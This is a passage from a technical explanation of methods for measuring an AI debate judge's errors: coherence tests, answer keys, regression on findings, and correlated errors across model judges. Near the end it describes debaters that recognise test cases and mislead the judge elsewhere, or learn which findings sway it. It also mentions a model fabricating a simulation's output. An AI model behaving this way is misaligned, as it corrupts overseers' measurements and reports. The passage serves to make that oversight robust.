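A judge who overreacts equally to evidence on both sides can pass the average test, but the movement test can catch this. That test uses the rule, mentioned earlier for betting markets, that changes in belief should on average match the fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this rule into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*.

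Let *b* be the judge's belief before a finding and *b*′ the belief after it. Movement is the squared change, (*b*′ − *b*)². Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 at a belief of 1/2 and zero at certainty. Multiplying out the brackets shows that movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(*b*′ − *b*)² − [*b*(1 − *b*) − *b*′(1 − *b*′)] = (2*b* − 1)(*b* − *b*′)

For a given starting belief, 2*b* − 1 is a fixed number. A rational judge's next belief averages *b*, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same holds for every later finding, and adding them up gives

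average total movement = average total reduction in uncertainty

The findings don't have to be independent. The right-hand side also shows that the test detects too much movement if beliefs tend to fall back towards 1/2, and too little if they tend to drift away from it.

Suppose a judge starts at 1/2 and receives two independent signals, each right 80% of the time. The first moves a correct judge to 0.8 or 0.2. Movement is 0.3² = 0.09, and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, also by 0.09. The second signal agrees with the first with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the belief then goes to 16/17 or 1/17. Otherwise it returns to 1/2. Therefore

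total movement = 0.09 + 0.68 × (16/17 − 0.8)² + 0.32 × 0.3² = 0.132

final uncertainty = 0.68 × (16/17 × 1/17) + 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.118

Uncertainty has fallen by 0.25 − 0.118 = 0.132, the same as the movement. A judge who thinks the signals are 90% reliable jumps to 0.9 or 0.1, and then to 81/82 or 1/82 or back to 1/2:

| Reliability the judge assumes | Total movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
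| 70% | 0.067 | 0.081 |
| 80% (correct) | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| 90% | 0.216 | 0.162 |

The overconfident judge's estimates move a third more than the reduction in uncertainty justifies, because it so often abandons strong initial estimates. With about 90 such cases, a standard test at the 5% significance level would detect this overconfidence 80% of the time.

A single signal would not have exposed the overconfident judge, whose movement and reduction are both 0.16 after one signal. At a starting belief of 1/2, the factor 2*b* − 1 is zero, so any update passes the test, even a jump to certainty. The test needs at least two findings, or cases where the starting belief is not 1/2.

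A judge can also fail the test in a single long debate. If the judge starts at 1/2, the total movement has less than a 5% probability of exceeding about 2.07. A judge that swings between 0.1 and 0.9 four times has moved 2.56. Very small total movement in one case doesn't prove an error, since the evidence may have been weak.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast geopolitical events and found that they moved their beliefs about 20% more than they should have. Predictions from an algorithm that forecasts baseball games during play moved slightly too little.

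### What the averages assume

The average and movement tests don't need the answer to any particular case, but they do assume that the judge's starting beliefs match how often the claims in the test are true. Suppose a judge starts at 0.8 on a set of claims of which only half are true, then receives one signal that is right 80% of the time and updates on it correctly. Its average belief falls to 0.72. Movement is 0.055, but uncertainty falls by only 0.007. This looks like severe overreaction, although the judge's only error was in its starting belief. An experimenter can make a good judge fail this way by filling the test with trick questions.

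The experimenter also can't drop cases because of how they turned out. Keeping only the debates in which the judge changed its verdict would make any judge look unstable. The cases should be independent of one another, and there must be enough of them. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 across all cases, which the correct judge above would reach in about 23 cases.

Random noise in the judge's reports adds false movement. If the noise in each reported belief has a standard deviation of 0.1, it adds about 0.02 to the movement at every step. Over two signals, that adds up to about 0.04, nearly as much as the overconfident judge's excess of 0.055. Asking for each belief several times and averaging the answers reduces the noise.

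### Random findings and chosen findings

Running the same judge on hearings where the experimenter draws the findings at random and on hearings where debaters choose them can separate selection neglect from other errors.

The ten coin flips from earlier show what to expect from a judge that updates correctly on each flip it sees but has selection neglect. In the random version, the judge sees three flips whose positions the experimenter picked before tossing the coin. In the chosen version, a reporter reports flips that landed heads, one at a time, up to three.

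| Flips the judge sees | Average final belief in the heads-heavy coin | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three picked in advance | 0.50 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Up to three heads, named by the reporter | 0.87 | 0.051 | 0.138 |

The judge passes both tests when the flips are random and fails both when they are chosen, which points to selection neglect. On chosen flips, its belief moves too little for the certainty it gains, because it hears evidence for only one side, so its belief never reverses. The belief of a judge that underweights all evidence also moves too little, but that judge would fail on random flips as well.

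Selection neglect could explain why a judge passes on random findings and fails on chosen ones, but so could counting overlapping evidence twice. Debaters may pick combinations that rarely come up at random, such as several witnesses who all repeat one rumour. To check for selection neglect, the experimenter can show the judge the same findings twice, with different accounts of how they were chosen. After three heads, the judge's probability should be 0.889 if someone chose in advance which flips to report, and 0.587 if the reporter names three heads whenever possible. A judge who gives the same answer both times is ignoring the selection.

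It is easier to see that a judge ignores how evidence was selected in consultancy than in debate. In debate, the two opponents push the judge's average in opposite directions, so a judge who ignores selection can still average 1/2.

### Comparing updates with Bayes' rule

An experimenter who has likelihood ratios can check each change in the judge's log-odds against Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which is the correlation between the changes a model makes and the changes Bayes' rule prescribes. Across five model families, the paper found more coherent updating in larger and more capable models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) explains how to compute the coefficient.

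A correlation doesn't detect errors of scale. The conservative judge who halves every weight still has a correlation of 1. The experimenter should therefore also report the slope, which is 1 for a correct judge and 1/2 for this one.

Filbry and colleagues also measured the size of the error. They invented worlds, each with eight possible proteins and six experiments, in which a model had to identify the right protein from experimental results. The model received all the probabilities it needed. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' estimates soon diverged from the correct ones. By the end, they gave the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer, and their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors. In a harder version that required simulation,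 Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made up the simulation's output. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal.

A debate judge rarely receives a table of probabilities, so it has to estimate each finding's weight. A version of Twenty Questions was closer to this situation, because the researchers compared each model's beliefs with those implied by its own estimates of how likely each answer was. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B's beliefs stayed mostly consistent with its estimates for up to ten answers. That rules out many errors in combining the estimates, but the estimates themselves could still be wrong.

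### Coherent and wrong

A judge that reads every signal backwards passes all five tests. In the two-signal example, its probability for the claim moves to 0.2 when the first signal supports the claim and to 0.8 when the signal opposes it. Its probabilities for the claim and its denial add up to 1, and they don't depend on the order of the signals or the debaters' names. Its average belief stays at 1/2, and its movement and reduction in uncertainty are both 0.132, the same as for the correct judge. Yet after one signal it favours the wrong answer 80% of the time, and only a comparison with known answers would reveal the error.

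Less extreme errors can pass too. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a judge who overlooks a whole class of findings still behaves coherently, like someone who never received them. Overreaction early in a hearing can also cancel underreaction later, as happened in one of their data sets. Conversely, disagreement between two judges doesn't necessarily mean that either is incoherent, because rational judges with different background beliefs can move apart on the same evidence.

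The tests become less informative once developers train a judge to pass them. A judge that answers 0.5 to every question passes the denial test and never changes its answer without reason. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. A varied set of checks is therefore harder to cheat. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers to remove contradictions. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Kim and colleagues trained models directly to stop their beliefs from drifting. The drift fell substantially, but accuracy stayed about the same.

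A developer can hold some checks out of training and evaluate only with those. Paleka and colleagues also suggest having an adversary search for checks the model is likely to fail. That would make superficial consistency harder to maintain, but the judge that reads every signal backwards would pass those checks too.

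## Estimating a machine judge's errors with known answers and other judges

The judge that reads every signal backwards passes every coherence test, but twenty cases with known answers would reveal the error, because it would get about sixteen wrong. Such cases can also show which way a judge tends to err and how far to trust its stated probabilities.

### What an answer key measures

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept false claims or reject true ones. If 90% of the claims in a test are true, a judge that accepts everything scores 90%. The experimenter should therefore record both the share of true claims the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and the share of false claims it rejects (its specificity).

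The key can also be used to check the judge's calibration. Of the claims to which a judge gives a probability of about 0.8, about 80% should be true. The result depends on who selected the evidence. In the earlier coin example, a judge with selection neglect is perfectly calibrated on flips picked in advance, but is overconfident by 30 percentage points after hearing three heads from a reporter who names three heads whenever possible. A calibration test on random evidence would not detect that overconfidence.

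If the judge gives a verdict after each finding, the experimenter can see whether the evidence moves it towards the truth. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) counts each change in a model's log-odds as positive if it moves towards the known outcome and negative if it moves away. Every model gave the true outcome a higher probability after 16 pieces of evidence than before seeing any. The backwards judge's changes would usually add up to a negative total.

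### The weight the judge gives each finding

Error rates don't reveal which findings mislead the judge. To find out, the experimenter can randomise what the judge sees:

1. List the true findings in a case.
2. For each hearing, toss a coin for every finding and show the judge those that come up heads, in random order. Tell the judge that chance made the selection.
3. Convert the verdict to log-odds.
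4. After many hearings, fit a linear regression:

log-odds of the verdict = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

*x*ᵢ is 1 if the judge saw finding *i* and 0 if not. The constant *b*₀ is the judge's starting log-odds, and *b*ᵢ is the weight it actually gives finding *i*. If the findings are independent, *b*ᵢ should equal the logarithm of the finding's likelihood ratio. The experimenter can check the weights against the network's likelihood ratios without knowing whether the claim is true.

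In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used this method to find which sentences in a document led a language model to make a particular statement. They removed random sets of sentences and regressed the log-odds of the statement on which ones remained. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a document of 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much. Their regression includes a penalty that sets most weights to zero and shrinks the others, so an experimenter who cares about the size of the nonzero weights should fit them again without the penalty.

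Suppose the regression gives these weights for the six findings from earlier (the judge's weights are invented, and its starting log-odds are 0):

| Finding | Correct weight (base 2) | This judge's weight |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +3 | +3 |
| F2 | +1 | +2.5 |
| F3 | +1 | +1 |
| G1 | −2 | −2 |
| G2 | −2 | −2 |
| G3 | −2 | −0.5 |

The judge overrates F2 and nearly ignores G3. Its verdict can range from 0.042 to 0.989, compared with 0.015 to 0.970 for an ideal judge, so a debater can push it higher than the network alone would suggest. It accepts the claim on 40 of the 64 subsets of the findings, while an ideal judge accepts it on 22. Even when it sees all six findings, its log-odds are +2 and its verdict is 0.8 instead of 1/3, so an opponent can't correct it by making sure that all the findings are presented.

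The number of hearings needed depends on how much the verdicts vary for other reasons. If the judge's log-odds typically differ from the fitted line by 1, a factor of two in the odds, 400 hearings are enough to estimate each weight to within about 0.2.

When findings depend on one another, a finding's single weight is only an average of its effects. In the burglary example with the two neighbours' calls, the regression would give even an ideal judge a weight of −2.9 for the earthquake. The earthquake's effect runs from 0, when the evidence includes neither call, to −5.2, when it includes both. Adding a term for each pair of findings captures most of this variation. With only a few findings, the experimenter can measure the verdict for every subset.

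The wording of a finding can matter as much as its content. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts. They then showed each model new tosses and measured how far its estimate moved. If *a* is the effect of the old proportion of heads on the final estimate, *S* is the effect of the new proportion, and there are *m* new tosses, the old evidence is worth

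*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

new tosses. For an ideal judge, *w* is 64 in both forms. For the nine models, it was between 20 and 53 for the record and between 9 and 151 for the summary, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a model first wrote the counts down as a reasoning step, both forms were worth 58 to 67. A debater who may choose between a record and a summary can therefore choose the finding's weight too, so the regression should treat the two forms as separate findings. Instructions to the judge can be another factor in the same experiment. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied them together with the evidence and found that the evidence determined which errors a judge detected, while the instructions determined which ones it reported.

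A model judge may also underweight what it already believed. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers before and after somebody proposed another answer. A Bayesian would give its prior log-odds a weight of 1. On arithmetic problems, the models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, a model that starts with odds of 8 to 1 on its own answer behaves as if the odds were 2.3 to 1. On some logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them separately.

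### Correcting the share of claims accepted

Suppose a judge accepts 85% of true claims and rejects 70% of false ones, and it accepts 60% of a new set of claims. If a share θ of the new claims is true, then

0.60 = 0.85 × θ + 0.30 × (1 − θ)

and θ = 0.30/0.55, or 54.5%. Counting confirms this. If 600 of 1,100 claims are true, the judge accepts 510 of those and 150 of the 500 false ones, which makes 660, or 60%. In general,

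share true = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts true and false claims equally often. Here it is 0.55, so the formula nearly doubles any error in the share of claims accepted. The correction also can't identify which verdicts are wrong, such as which 150 of the 660 accepted claims are false.

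The two error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of known answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine this uncertainty with that of the new verdicts. Let *p* be the share accepted out of *n* new claims, *q*₁ the sensitivity, measured on *m*₁ true claims, and *q*₀ the specificity, measured on *m*₀ false ones. The variance of the corrected share is approximately

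[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

With 1,000 new verdicts and a key split evenly between true and false claims, the example gives these 95% margins:

| Known answers | Margin around 54.5% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±21 points |
| 200 | ±12 points |
| 2,000 | ±6 points |

The uncorrected 60% would have a margin of only ±3 points, which excludes the true value. Collecting more verdicts makes little difference when there are few known answers. With 200 known answers and unlimited verdicts, the corrected estimate still has a margin of ±10 points.

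If the experimenter could get answers for 200 of the new claims, chosen at random, counting the true ones would estimate the share of true claims with a margin of error of ±7 percentage points, without using the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. If it is equally accurate on true and false claims, it must be right at least about 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the claims are true. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set. For weaker judges, the correction is useful mainly when nobody can get answers for the new claims, and then the known answers have to come from other claims.

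Lee and colleagues' correction still works if the proportion of true claims differs between the key and the new set, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption when it uses a key of 164 pairs to correct GPT-5.4's classification of 65,704 pairs as similar or not.

The assumption can fail badly when the judge assesses two different systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The denominator in the formula was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared key put it 33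 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Another method, with a separate key for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates for each model and making weaker claims when the denominator is small. A debate designer would need separate error rates for each pair of debaters.

### Estimating errors from agreement

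Without any known answers, the experimenter can estimate judges' error rates by asking several judges about the same claims. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates against that guess. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is true, giving reliable judges more influence, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The method assumes that, given the right answer, the judges err independently of one another.

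The simplest case shows why this can work. Suppose half the claims are true, and three judges are each right with probability *a* on true and false claims alike. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

rate of agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If *a* is 0.8, any two judges agree 68% of the time. Solving for *a* from 68% agreement gives either 0.8 or 0.2, because three judges who are right only 20% of the time agree just as often. The method therefore has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

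Now suppose the judges share a misconception that makes all three wrong on 20% of the claims, half of them true and half false. On the rest, each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Their real accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Any two agree on all of the first group and 82% of the second, or 85.6% overall. Solving for *a* gives 0.92, so the method overstates their accuracy by 20 percentage points. The votes would not reveal the mistake, because all three judges agree on 78.4% of the claims, exactly as three independent judges with 92% accuracy would.

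Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

both accept a false claim = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) *e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

If two judges each have an error rate of 20%, both are wrong in 4% of cases when their errors are independent and in 8.8% when their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers the 8.8% to 7.2%, while keeping it at 0.3 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.1%. Making the judges more accurate can therefore prevent more shared errors than making them more independent.

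Gorbett and colleagues also extend the denial test to two judges. If both judges accept a claim and its denial, they share an error, whichever statement is true. But if both accept only the false statement, the test can't detect the error, because the verdicts follow the same pattern as when both judges are right. Counting the shared contradictions therefore gives a lower limit on shared error, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that the verdicts can't justify a higher one without further assumptions.

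### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models' errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the equivalent number of independent votes is

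*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Ambiguous questions explain only part of this, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on questions where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed. Dawid and Skene's method reached 70.7% accuracy, slightly below the 72.0% of a majority vote. On another dataset, it did better than the majority vote (89.5% against 88.7%).

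The pattern appears in other subjects too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Using better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. In a small exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, so high confidence doesn't rule out a shared error.

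Choosing judges from different developers may not help much. Kohli's panel was worth even fewer votes (1.93) with only the best model from each developer. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs among 15 open models, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. With one reading method, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (9.8%). With another method, that rate was slightly higher for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (8.4%). When they used the models' stated answers instead, adjusted for a tendency to say yes, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false on three of the datasets.

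Some errors that model judges share show up only when their ratings are compared with people's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model judges' ratings of a response's wordiness correlated with its length at 0.87, while human ratings correlated at 0.44. Adding more model judges or swapping the order of the responses would not reveal a bias that all the judges have.

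The danger is greatest in research that is hard to check. Some plans would have AI systems do much of the research on making their successors safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no system is trying to sabotage the work. Some of the research depends on judgments that people systematically get wrong, such as whether an experiment is evidence of how a system will behave in use. Training the systems on reviewers' approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Because the systems share data and training methods, they may also make the same mistakes.

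Such errors can add up even when each result is sound. Ten independent papers, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of a system being safe, together multiply the odds that it is safe by 1,024, but if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing debate protocols have no good way to combine uncertain conclusions that depend on one another. The evidence on model panels supports their concern about correlation, but their claim that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones is still mostly a prediction.

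### When the key no longer fits

Answer keys usually come from settled questions, which tend to be easier than the questions for which a designer wants debate. A judge's error patterns on the easier questions may not carry over to the harder ones. Gorbett and colleagues trained a program to find the false claims among those that two models had both accepted. Given one false and one true claim from a familiar dataset, the program identified the false one about 82% of the time. On unfamiliar datasets, its accuracy fell to between 64% and 66%.

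Debaters may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test what the experimenters are looking for. A debater that recognised test cases could argue honestly in those and mislead the judge in the rest, which would make the judge's measured error rates too low.

Training debaters against the judge can change its error rates without any such recognition. Suppose the judge from the earlier example still accepts 85% of true claims, but the debaters learn which findings sway it, and it now rejects only 50% of false ones. If 54.5% of the claims are still true, the judge accepts 69% of all claims. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate that 71% are true. The designer would conclude that the debaters had become more honest, when they had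 only become better at misleading the judge. In an extreme case, an impossible estimate would reveal the error. If the judge accepted 90% of a large set of claims, the old rates would imply that 109% of them were true.

Debaters are especially likely to find the errors the judge already tends to make. Kawada and Kellis found that models accepted wrong answers more readily when they were likely to make the same mistake themselves. Such errors lowered accuracy more than equally frequent random ones, so a test with known answers that uses random mistakes would make the judge seem more reliable than it is.

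One precaution is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones, indistinguishable from them in format and subject. About 45 planted false claims would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the judge's rejection rate from 70% to 50%. The planted cases have to be as hard as the real ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can settle but the judge can't, or having one team hide errors in a body of research for another team to find. Neither approach covers mistakes that no expert would recognise.

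The answer key also has to be fresh, because debaters and judges may learn the answers if developers use it repeatedly in training. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research problems whose solutions appeared after the models' training data ended. Events with newly known outcomes would do the same for forecasts.

Finally, the designer should measure the judge's error rates again on the evidence debaters currently choose, and repeat this whenever the debaters or the judge are trained further. The regression also provides a check that needs no answer key. For the judge with the invented weights, it predicts log-odds of 3.5, or a verdict of 0.92, when only F2 and F3 are shown. If debaters who choose those two findings regularly get 0.98 instead, they have found wording or a combination of arguments that moves the judge more than the findings did in random hearings. The designer can then add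 that presentation to the list of findings and run the regression again.
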